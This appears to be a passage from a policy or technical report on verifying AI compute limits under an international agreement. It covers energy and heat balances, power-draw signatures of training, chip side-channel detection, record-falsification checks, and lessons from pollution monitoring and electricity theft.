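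Comparing short periods can also reduce the effect of calibration error, if the operator wasn't training secretly all year. Suppose the σ of 0.5% consists of a constant part of 0.4% and a part of 0.3% that varies from quarter to quarter. When the verifier compares one quarter with the average of the other three, the constant part cancels. The σ of the difference is 0.3% × √(1 + 1/3), or 0.35%, and the threshold for that quarter falls from 28 to about 20 GWh. A run spread evenly over all four quarters would also cancel, so this comparison would not detect it.

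A monthly balance requires the operator to declare monthly totals for each kind of job, which reveal more about its business than annual totals do. The mix of jobs also changes more from month to month than from year to year, so predictions based on average energy per operation are less reliable over shorter periods.

### Meter error and the energy-to-computation gap

The thresholds above assume that the prediction for the declared work is nearly perfect. Measurements on A100 chips by Kimpson and colleagues show that a verifier today would fall far short of that. Their tightest bound, β = 0.059 of a chip's capacity, holds for a single A100 under conditions that nobody can yet guarantee, so applying it to a site full of H100s is only an illustration.

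Take a site with 700,000 H100s. If they are busy roughly 80% of the time, it averages about 800 megawatts. Its capacity over a year, at the 16-bit peak, is

700,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁸ operations

and 0.059 of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁷. That is roughly ten times the 1.2 × 10²⁶ that meter error could hide.

| Limit applied to the site | Share of capacity | Operations hidden in a year |
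|---|---|---|
| Energy and number format known | 1.16 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Computation actually hidden in experiments | 0.41 | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| Declared work also re-executed at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| All of Kimpson and colleagues' conditions | 0.059 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| The same, with each chip's overhead measured directly | 0.030 | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Meter error alone, with a σ of 0.5% | 0.005 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

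The gap is large because, even with all of the conditions met, a verifier can't account for up to about 46 watts per A100. The uncertain overhead contributes 31 watts, and the possible mismatch between the operator's chips and the verifier's contributes about 15. On a chip that draws about 400 watts at full load, 46 watts is more than 11%. The threshold from meter error is 1.65%, and a better electricity meter would lower that threshold but not the 46 watts.

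The threshold from meter error has a stated probability of detection, while β assumes the worst value of every uncertain quantity at once. A real site would therefore probably leave less room for hidden training than β implies. The bound of 0.059 assumes the declared work uses 97% of the chips' peak capacity, which no real job does. At 40%, the same formula gives about 0.048, or 1.0 × 10²⁷ operations. The overhead range also includes the brief peak just after heavy work, and 700,000 chips could hardly average that peak level for a year.

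Those corrections might halve the estimate, but it would still exceed meter error. The safe way to combine the two uncertainties is to add their limits, which gives about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly all of it from the link between energy and computation. Adding their squares, as a verifier would for two meters, doesn't work here because it assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. An operator can push the energy per operation in whichever direction helps it by choosing the voltage, the data and the number format.

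Energy records are much stronger evidence when the operator declares no work at all. If an agreement required a 100-megawatt hall to be switched off for 90 days, the verifier would expect it to use almost no electricity, and the operator could not blame inefficient work for any extra use. A 0.5% meter error would also be very small because the reading itself would be. The 9.8 GWh that H100s need for 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore be obvious, whereas in a hall busy serving customers it would be less than 5% of the quarter's electricity and easy to explain as slightly inefficient work.

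### More efficient chips raise the limit

A meter's error is a percentage of the electricity it measures, so the smallest concealed energy use that can be detected at an 800-megawatt site stays at 115 GWh a year, whatever chips the site contains. But the amount of training that 115 GWh can support keeps growing.

| Chip and number format | Training possible with 115 GWh |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
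| Rubin, 16-bit | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers makes more difference here than switching from the H100 to Rubin. On Rubin, the switch to 8-bit raises the peak rate more than fourfold, compared with twofold on the A100. A verifier who didn't know which format the hidden run used would have to assume the shortest format that works for training.

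With the new chips, even modest sites matter. Nvidia is working with the Japanese company Noetra on a national AI site with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would draw about 69 megawatts. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days with 16-bit numbers or in 6 days with 8-bit ones. At a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips, the annual threshold of 14 GWh corresponds to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit training, slightly more than an operator could hide at the 800-megawatt site with H100s.

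Whether this matters depends on how negotiators define the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A limit tied to the largest runs would have risen just as fast, and probably faster than the amount of computation an energy balance can miss. But an agreement meant to slow AI would more likely fix the limit or lower it over time, especially if better algorithms let developers get the same results each year with a third as many operations as the year before.

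If the limit on training compute stayed fixed, meters would have to become more accurate as chips became more efficient. To catch 10²⁶ FLOP of 8-bit training on Rubin chips at an 800-megawatt site, an annual balance would need a σ of 0.04%, and a 90-day balance would need 0.17%. The strictest British accuracy limits for metering large grid connections correspond to a σ of about 0.3%.

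## What does the timing of power draw show that totals do not?

At the largest sites, a run of 10²⁷ operations can go undetected in an energy total, and the total is little help in telling whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. A record of moment-to-moment power draw can sometimes distinguish the two, because the chips in a large training run work in sync.

### Why training has a beat

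Training consists of many short iterations. In each one, every chip processes its own share of the data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange these results, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange is finished. They usually draw less power while they communicate and wait, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each iteration.

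This cycle typically repeats about once a second, or at one hertz (Hz). Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model the high-power phase as 55–80% of each cycle, followed by a drop in power of about 30%. For a run that draws 600 megawatts, that is a swing of 180 megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed much more, 80–95% of their load, in a fraction of a second. The cycle can also be slower, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range from once a second to once every few tens of seconds.

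Inference has no such shared rhythm. Customers send requests at unrelated times, and the serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate groups of servers don't wait for one another, so their fluctuations partly cancel. If 10,000 servers each fluctuate by 100 watts independently, their total fluctuates by about √10,000 × 100 watts, or 10 kilowatts, compared with a megawatt if they all fluctuate together.

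Grid engineers have seen regular swings of this kind. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes about a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, in which data center load rose and fell roughly every 2.5 seconds. At first this looked like a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded a much faster oscillation, at nearly 15 Hz, that came from uninterruptible power supplies rather than computation, so a regular swing does not prove that training took place.

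### Following the beat at the facility meter

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a verifier could find the beat with a single meter outside the operator's control. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute stretches of power using Ko and Zhu's model. In the training cases, one large run accounted for 90% of the AI computers' peak power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. In the honest cases, inference replaced the large run.

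The beat is hard to follow because it wanders. Each iteration waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore cut each five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power varied at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. A computer then searched for the path through the frames with the highest score:

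score = (sum of L − sum of jumps) / 36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the strength at the path's frequency and the typical strength in that frame. The jumps are the number of 1/16 Hz steps the path moves between frames. A real beat gives a high score even if it drifts, because a path that follows it loses few points for jumps. Noise can be strong at different frequencies from one frame to the next, but a path that follows it loses points for jumping between them.

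The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1% of honest traces exceeded it. The detector then caught every undisguised run when the beat's frequency varied moderately and 96% when it varied most. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 23% once the frequency varied by about 0.4 Hz.

These results need at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a time τ reduces a swing of frequency f to this fraction of its size:

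|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

For a beat of 1 Hz, half-second averages preserve 64% of the swing. One-second averages remove it completely, because each covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. In the simulations, detection fell to 32% with one-second averages and to 33% with only one reading a second. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out faster variations, and a meter with a sharp filter needs about 3.4 readings a second.

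A 1% false-alarm rate per five minutes would still produce about 260 false alarms in an honest 90-day quarter. For longer records, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 honest ones, and p is roughly the share of those honest windows that scored at least as high. After each window, they multiply a running total by 1/(2√p), and they raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 0.5 cuts it by about 30%. Five windows in a row at p = 0.01 would trigger the alarm. If the honest windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier watches.

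The main weakness is that every trace came from a model. Ko and Zhu based the training part on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and did not check it against real traces. The method also detects any repeating schedule, whatever its cause. In a separate test, more elaborate classifiers mistook five kinds of non-training load for training in at least 97% of traces, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and customer requests that arrived at regular intervals. If an agreement allows small training jobs, the detector will find their repeating schedules too, without showing how large each job is.

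Batteries could also remove the beat before it reaches the meter, and operators have legitimate reasons to install them, such as meeting a utility's limits on power swings. Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's power swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts, far less than the 180-megawatt swing in the example. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the chips. A meter on the batteries would also work, because they have to charge and discharge in time with the beat to hide it.

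### Recognizing work on individual chips

Other researchers have measured real hardware, but only one chip or one server at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They collected 930 five-second traces, covering training and inference with 17 open language models as well as 25 non-AI workloads, and trained a classifier to tell the three kinds of work apart. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data.

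A single chip has no others to wait for, so the regular swing in its power draw is weak. Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4% on one A100. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier relies on finer detail, especially the brief drop in current when the chip updates the model's parameters, which occurs because memory speed limits that step. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, but that is still about 39,000 a second. Nobody knows yet how well it would transfer to other types of chip.

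Kimpson's later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests the signature matching described earlier, which needs no examples of training. The monitor flags any current that looks different from recordings of the declared work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training among the inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Other undeclared programs also set it off, so an alarm indicates undeclared work but not necessarily training.

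This method depends on reference recordings that cover all declared work and nothing else. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly, which at least makes the mistake obvious. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all of one kind of hidden training and stayed quiet during declared work. Running some known training as a test did not expose the problem, because the monitor still flagged ordinary training. The verifier must therefore ensure that the chip does only declared work during the recordings.

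Reference recordings also go out of date quickly. In a small trial, a reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same session. References recorded over several days did much better, but an inspector who made one months later would not know how much the chip's normal current had changed since.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. One reading a second was enough because the classifier could use differences in memory use and data traffic as well as the timing of power draw.

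It wrongly labeled about 3% of other work as training. If that rate held at the imagined facility, some 2,700 of its 87,500 chips would appear to be training at any moment, even if all were serving customers. A more serious limit is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Old counter logs are therefore no more trustworthy than the operator's other logs, unless the chips protected and signed the readings at the time.

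### Disguised training

All four studies also tested training that someone had altered to look like permitted work.

| Study | Most disguises | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated facility) | At least 95% detected in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | At least 99.9% of windows | No adaptive disguise tested |
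| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | At least 99.6% on several GPUs at once | 43–87% for new disguises based on knowledge of the classifier |

Disguises also waste some of the operator's computation. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter did not slow the chips, but it needed 93% more computation to train a small model equally well, or 81% more after careful tuning. Even with that disguise, the combined test caught 87% of runs within a day. Nearly all of the others would have escaped no matter how long the verifier watched.

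The extra computation makes a run easier to find in the energy totals. If the 93% penalty also applied to large models, a run that normally takes 10²⁶ operations on H100s would use about 189 gigawatt-hours instead of 98. An operator who hid the beat in the run's power draw would then have to hide almost twice as much electricity.

### What existing equipment records

A verifier could run the facility test on an old recording as easily as on a live one if someone kept the high-frequency readings. The records that normally survive were sampled much too infrequently for the test.

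| Equipment | Usual readings | Can it capture a 1 Hz beat? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One total every 15 to 60 minutes | No |
| Building management system | One every minute to every 15 minutes | No |
| Utility control system | About one a second | No, only slower beats |
| Phasor measurement unit | 30 or 60 a second | Yes |
| Fault recorder | At least 960 a second | Only briefly, around a fault |

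A 15-minute average reduces a 1 Hz swing to less than 1/2,800 of its size. The 180-megawatt swing would change the average by at most 64 kilowatts, which is far too little to notice at a large site, and no later analysis can recover the swing from the averages.

Readings taken once a second can still show slow beats. One-second averages preserve 76% of a swing like Dominion's 2.5-second one. They may also help to find a training run that an operator has split among several sites. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose checking whether the power at different substations moves together. If N sites fluctuate equally and every pair has correlation ρ, their index is

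(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For three sites, the measure of how closely their power draw moves together is 0.33 if they are independent and 1 if they move in perfect step. So far the method has worked only in a simulated grid with three AI data centers. It also assumes synchronized episodes of 10–30 seconds, much longer than the usual exchange between chips.

Phasor measurement units, which utilities use to follow fast changes in voltage and current, are the most promising existing source of timing data because they are fast enough and the data center's operator doesn't control them. Dominion's record shows that a utility can keep such data for about a year, but the rules don't generally require it. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, requires in its standard *PRC-002-3* that fault recorders take at least 16 readings per cycle of alternating current. The standard requires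 owners of disturbance recorders to keep data retrievable for only ten days.

Even these recordings may be missing. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2024), from the Texas grid operator, describes several cases where companies had no data because they had set their recorders' triggers badly. It proposes new monitoring rules for loads above 75 megavolt-amperes. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) called for action on data centers' effects on the grid, including action on instruments. But Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that the actions are not mandatory.

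### Storing a year of fast readings

Storage is not the obstacle. A year has 31.5 million seconds. If each reading takes 16 bytes, half for the time and half for the power, one meter produces

2 × 31.5 million × 16 bytes ≈ 1 gigabyte a year

at 2 Hz, and about 10 gigabytes at 20 Hz. Keeping a separate record for each of the imagined facility's 2,430 racks would take 2.5 to 25 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The operator or utility would have to save the original readings and not just their averages. To make later editing detectable, it could give the verifier a hash of each day's file, as some of the designs described earlier do for network traffic.

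Storing raw current readings from every chip would take about 1.1 exabytes a year for the whole facility. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 readings a second, which at two bytes each comes to 12.6 terabytes per chip per year. The detector uses only 25 numbers for every five seconds of current, and storing just those would take about 55 terabytes a year for the facility. But the verifier would then have to trust the device that calculated them, and could not apply a better method to the raw readings later.

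### What 15-minute records still show

Even records with infrequent readings can show when large jobs started and stopped. If a third of the imagined facility's chips go from idle to training, Vercellino and colleagues' server measurements imply that IT power rises by about 16 megawatts and the site's total by almost 20. The rise in the total would be easy to see because it is more than a fifth of the site's average power.

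The verifier can even estimate the starting time to within a few minutes. If power rises by ΔP at a time t after the start of an interval of length T, then

average power = P₁ + ΔP × (1 − t/T)

The average power over an interval can show when a step in power occurred within it. If a site steps from 60 to 80 megawatts and the average for that 15-minute interval is 72, the step came six minutes in. If other changes at the site make the average uncertain by 1 megawatt, the time is uncertain by 45 seconds, or by 3 minutes in an hourly record.

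The verifier can compare these times with the declared job log. If a large declared job has no matching step in power draw, it may never have run, and the operator should have to explain any step that matches no declared job. Like energy totals, this comparison works poorly when training replaces inference, because the step would be only about 2 megawatts at the grid connection and ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide it. The operator could also report a training job as a large batch of inference that started at the same time, and the times would still match.

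Some sudden changes in power draw are not caused by jobs starting or ending. Cheerla describes a fault in Virginia in July 2024 after which about 1,500 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power and stayed off the grid for hours. In the grid record alone, the servers would appear to have stopped, although they may have kept working. The verifier needs the utility's fault log and the backup generators' records before it treats a sudden drop as the end of a job.

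Customer demand usually rises during the day and falls at night, while a long training run draws nearly constant power apart from interruptions. If an operator declares only customer service but the site's power draw stays flat for six weeks, the site deserves a closer look. However, some operators fill quiet hours with inference jobs that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents, which can make an honest operator's power draw just as flat.

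## Which falsified records would the balances expose?

Most tests so far treat the physical records as genuine. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, assume that nobody can forge the meter readings and that the declared work actually ran. An operator hiding a training run has reason to violate both assumptions.

At the imagined facility, the concealed training run used 63,000 megawatt-hours of site electricity, of which 50,400 went to IT equipment. The operator could try to hide the run with several kinds of false entries.

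| False entry | Balance that breaks | Size of the gap | Gap divided by σ | Record that must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understated electricity | Electricity and heat | 63,000 MWh | 23 | Heat readings, or the utility's own meter data |
| Unmetered cable or generator for the run's chips | Electricity and heat | 50,400 MWh | 18 | Heat readings |
| Altered cooling logs, to match understated electricity | Heat and water | 60 million liters | 4 | Water company's bills |
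| Overstated idle time | Electricity and computation | 42,000 MWh | 8 | Meters on the panels that feed the racks |
| Invented customer jobs in place of the run | Electricity and computation | 3,500 MWh | 0.5 | Saved results of the jobs |

The last two rows assume that the verifier can predict the energy use of the declared work to within 5%. The other rows use the meter errors calculated earlier.

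Smaller runs leave smaller gaps between the records. Omitting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninth the size of a 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, from the electricity record creates a gap of about 2.6σ between electricity and heat, which a verifier would usually notice. The gap between electricity and water is only 0.4σ, so if an operator lowered the electricity and cooling logs together, a verifier would not detect the change from the water bills.

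If an operator alters records so that every balance still closes, the changes leave no residual. An operator that keeps all the records can run the same calculations as the verifier and adjust whatever doesn't fit before handing the records over. The test therefore depends on the records that the operator can't change.

### Which meters would restore the test

The verifier doesn't need to control every sensor. The meter at the grid connection is the most useful one. If the utility sends its readings straight to the verifier, removing 63,000 megawatt-hours from the operator's copy creates a gap of about 80σ.

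The operator could then hide electricity only by getting it from a source the grid meter doesn't measure. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting sites for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Sealed heat meters on the main cooling loops also guard against this all year, because chips powered by a hidden cable heat the same water. Together, the grid meter and the heat meters establish how much energy the site used.

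Meters on the main switchboards come next, since they show where the energy went. If each switchboard supplies 2.7 megawatts of IT equipment, as at Meta's site, the imagined facility needs at least 26 switchboards. If the operator declares a hall idle, its switchboards should carry about a sixth of their working load. The operator can't explain a full load there by claiming that it served customers inefficiently in another hall.

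No meter exposes invented jobs. The independent record for those is the saved results, protected by daily hashes like those suggested earlier for power readings. The hashes don't prove that an entry is true, but they make the operator commit to any false entry that day, before it knows what questions will come up later. If a third of the declared chip-hours are invented, 12 random reruns have a 99% chance of including at least one false job.

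*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share. But a utility that is independent of a company may not be independent of a government. The worst case considered in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is a government that colludes with all its domestic companies. The verifier then can't treat the electricity bill as independent evidence and needs its own meters.

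Those meters sit inside the operator's building, so both sides have to trust them. Baker and colleagues propose putting them in tamper-evident enclosures watched by cameras. To reassure the operator, they would let it inspect a random sample of the meters for unauthorized functions.

### How custody fails

Air pollution regulators have tried for years, with mixed results, to stop the people they regulate from taking their own measurements. In China, city governments used to run the monitoring stations whose readings their superiors used to judge them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings just before and just after each city's stations became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. Automating the stations would not have made the air dirtier, so the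 earlier figures were probably too low.

Automation protected the data but did not stop officials from tampering with the air around the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near the stations and others in Xi'an who stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. Neither trick would have broken a seal on the instrument. The equivalent at a data center would be a valve that lets warm coolant bypass a sealed heat meter, so inspectors have to check the pipes and wiring as well as the seals.

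In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to keep them from getting close to local officials. Officials got close to them anyway by giving them other contracts. Fisman and colleagues show that the chance of a city awarding its assigned firm another contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, the stations' readings showed cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. The researchers roughly estimate that this undid 65–130% of the reform's improvement in the cities involved.

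Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more direct conflict of interest, because the plants they audited chose and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulate pollution when the true figure was 59%. The research funder 3ie (2019) describes how the researchers tested a remedy by assigning auditors to plants at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool and having independent agencies recheck a random share of their reports. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants subsequently polluted less.

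A verifier could hire its meter technicians on the same terms. The Chinese case suggests adding a ban on other business with the operator, though Fisman and colleagues suspect that such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding.

Satellites measure pollution much less precisely than ground stations, but local officials can't distort their readings by spraying water on them. Knowledge at Wharton reports on a study of 256 Chinese coal plants whose monitors recorded a 13.9% fall in sulfur dioxide. At 113 plants in regions with stricter standards, NASA satellite data showed more pollution than the monitors did. Falsified reductions are one possible explanation, according to the study. Water bills could provide a similar check on a data center's records.

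### Checking old records for signs of invention

Sealed meters cannot help verify records from before they were installed, but the verifier can still check whether those records look like real machines produced them.

Cooling logs can be tested against the weather, because cooling energy and water use should both follow it. An operator who invents the logs has to reproduce this pattern hour by hour. Multiplying genuine logs by two-thirds preserves the pattern, but may make the recorded fan power inconsistent with the recorded airflow. The power of a variable-speed fan rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so moving two-thirds as much air takes about 30% of the power, not 67%.

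Readings from related sensors should also change together. When a large job starts, the electricity meter jumps, the returning coolant warms within minutes, and the tower fans then speed up. *Time Constant* (2024) tested how well the response times of industrial equipment reveal false readings and commands. Its detector caught every attack that rapidly switched equipment on and off and 83% of those in which false readings followed a smooth, realistic curve, but only 31% of those that swapped the values of two sensors and 17% of the hardest type to detect. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a record is genuine.

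The noise in a sensor's readings can identify the sensor that produced them. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) studied 44 sensors of six types in water treatment and distribution systems. Tiny manufacturing flaws gave each sensor its own noise pattern, which let the researchers identify sensors with up to 97% accuracy. A verifier could use this method to check whether an old log came from the thermometer now on the pipe, but only if the operator saved raw readings, because averaging over 15 minutes would remove most of the noise.

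An operator might hide what it did in one quarter by presenting a genuine record from another. Grid frequency can expose this if the site's equipment logged it. The frequency drifts slightly around 50 or 60 Hz, and *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings* (2020) explains that the fluctuations are consistent across a whole interconnected grid and differ from one moment to the next. Monitoring networks archive them, including one that covers North America, so a verifier can match the site's log to the archive and find out when the equipment recorded it. The match authenticates the timestamps but not the power readings logged with them, and an operator with access to the archive could copy the right frequencies into a forgery.

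Missing records deserve the same scrutiny as suspicious ones. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American air quality monitors for shutdowns that coincided with expected pollution, and found clusters of monitors with such shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. At a data center, the verifier could check whether gaps in the heat log fall in hours when the utility recorded high demand.

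### What electricity theft shows about energy balances

Utilities use a simple energy balance to detect electricity theft. They put a meter at the transformer that supplies a neighborhood and compare its reading with the total from the customers' meters. A gap suggests that someone is drawing power without paying for it.

The gap can also point to the false meter. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) looks for customers whose readings are statistically associated with the gap over time. Suppose one meter records only a fraction a of the true use. If it reads r in some hour, then

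missing electricity = r × (1 − a) / a

so the gap rises and falls in step with that customer's readings. A verifier could apply this to the switchboards in a data center. It works less well if the cheat replaces the readings with invented ones instead of scaling them down.

Malaysia's use of transformer meters against people who steal electricity to mine cryptocurrency is a real test of whether energy balances can expose hidden computing. Detected cases of electricity theft of all kinds rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, according to Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026). Investigators also use drones and handheld thermal devices to find buildings that give off too much heat.

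The share of the theft that the meters catch can't be calculated from these figures. The 5,133 cases over those five years involved losses of RM41 million. The headline of The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* gives a total about 100 times larger, though the two figures cover different groups of customers and aren't strictly comparable. DW puts the mining losses since 2020 at more than $1 billion and reports that the utility had identified 13,827 premises. At the least, a large amount of computing went unmetered for years while Malaysia was looking for it.

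### Innocent causes of a gap

Faults in honest records can easily set off an alarm. At the imagined facility, the alarm level for the balance of electricity and heat is about 5,400 megawatt-hours, and two of these four faults would exceed it.

| Cause | Example | Effect over the quarter | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter drift | A flow meter reads 3% high on average | 5,700 MWh of heat that never existed | A gap that grows slowly, and a calibration test |
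| Leak | The towers' supply pipe loses a liter a second | 7.8 million extra liters, or 4% of the water | Water use that continues when the towers are off |
| Maintenance | Electricians disconnect one switchboard meter for two weeks | 900 MWh missing | Work orders and readings from the meter upstream |
| Lost logs | A software fault deletes three days of heat readings | 6,300 MWh missing | Gaps in the time stamps |

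None of these is part of the ordinary measurement error that σ describes, so false alarms would be more common than the statistics alone suggest, at least until the verifier had learned how the site normally operates.

### How often would an alarm be false?

When cheating is rare, most alarms are false, even if the test is very good. *EnThM* (2026), a method for detecting electricity theft, reports catching 99.88% of thefts with false alarms in 0.25% of honest cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 customers are thieves. At those rates, the method would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 250 honest customers, so about 71% of its alarms would be false.

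In general, if a share p of the records conceal a violation, the test detects a violation with probability d, and it gives a false alarm with probability f, then

share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a verifier runs quarterly tests on the 96 AI sites that Epoch AI covers, or 384 tests a year, and that in four of those tests the operator is hiding a run of 3.3σ.

| Alarm rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
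|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, 5% false-alarm rate | 3.8 | 19 | 83% |
| One balance, 1% false-alarm rate | 3.3 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Two independent balances that must both fail, each at 5% | 3.6 | 1.0 | 21% |

Flagging a record only when two balances fail works best, but only if the two balances share no meter. A grid meter that reads low would make grid power disagree with both the heat measurements and the rack panels. The rule also misses falsified records that break only one balance, such as those that overstate idle time.

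The right false-alarm rate is partly a political question. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government would accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

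### From alarm to finding

An alarm should start an inquiry that the parties agreed on in advance. Baker and colleagues list responses of rising severity, and a procedure for energy and cooling records could follow the same order:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation and rechecks units, time zones and missing hours. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle this quietly.
2. Technicians test the suspect meters against a reference instrument, and the verifier obtains copies of the data from the utility and the water company.
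3. The verifier narrows the gap to particular dates, switchboards and cooling units, then reruns more of the jobs declared there and interviews the staff who were on duty.
4. If the gap remains, inspectors get more access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case the operator switches off some or all of its chips while they investigate.

The timing of a discrepancy often helps distinguish a fault from a violation. Suppose the recorded heat exceeds the recorded electricity by 5,600 megawatt-hours over a quarter. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasted three weeks would add about 11 megawatts of heat on the day it started and remove them on the day it ended. A drifting flow meter could produce the same quarterly total through an excess that grows gradually and averages 2.6 megawatts.

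*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also calls for an agreed budget of faults in its own equipment, beyond which suspicion begins. A similar budget would suit lost logs. If the operator could lose 1% of its readings, the gaps could total about 22 hours a quarter, enough time for the whole imagined facility to perform roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The three lost days in the example would exceed the budget and require an explanation even if nothing else looked wrong.

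Someone also has to start the procedure. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states have tended not to demand special inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that anomalies in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Given the false-alarm figures above, an automatic trigger is much safer if it starts the procedure at the first step rather than skipping to the last.

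The working paper calls for every investigation to attribute the anomaly to either technical error or malice, which may be hard to do with records from months earlier. An agreement probably needs a third outcome, "unresolved", with its own consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones.

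### False accusations or deterrence?

Ambiguous gaps could undermine an agreement. The working paper warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and it cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a reason not to act on unclear technical signs. Daley adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Each extra verification measure may expose more secrets, which gives the other side a reason to refuse.

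The case for deterrence starts from the fact that a cheat who wants to stay in an agreement has to remain hidden. According to the working paper, such a party will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the penalty for being caught is three times the value of the secret model, a detection chance of just over one-third is enough to deter cheating. The cheat also has to keep every record consistent, because the verifier needs only one contradiction to expose the falsification. Ten independent checks that each have a 20% chance of exposing a false history would together expose it 89% of the time.

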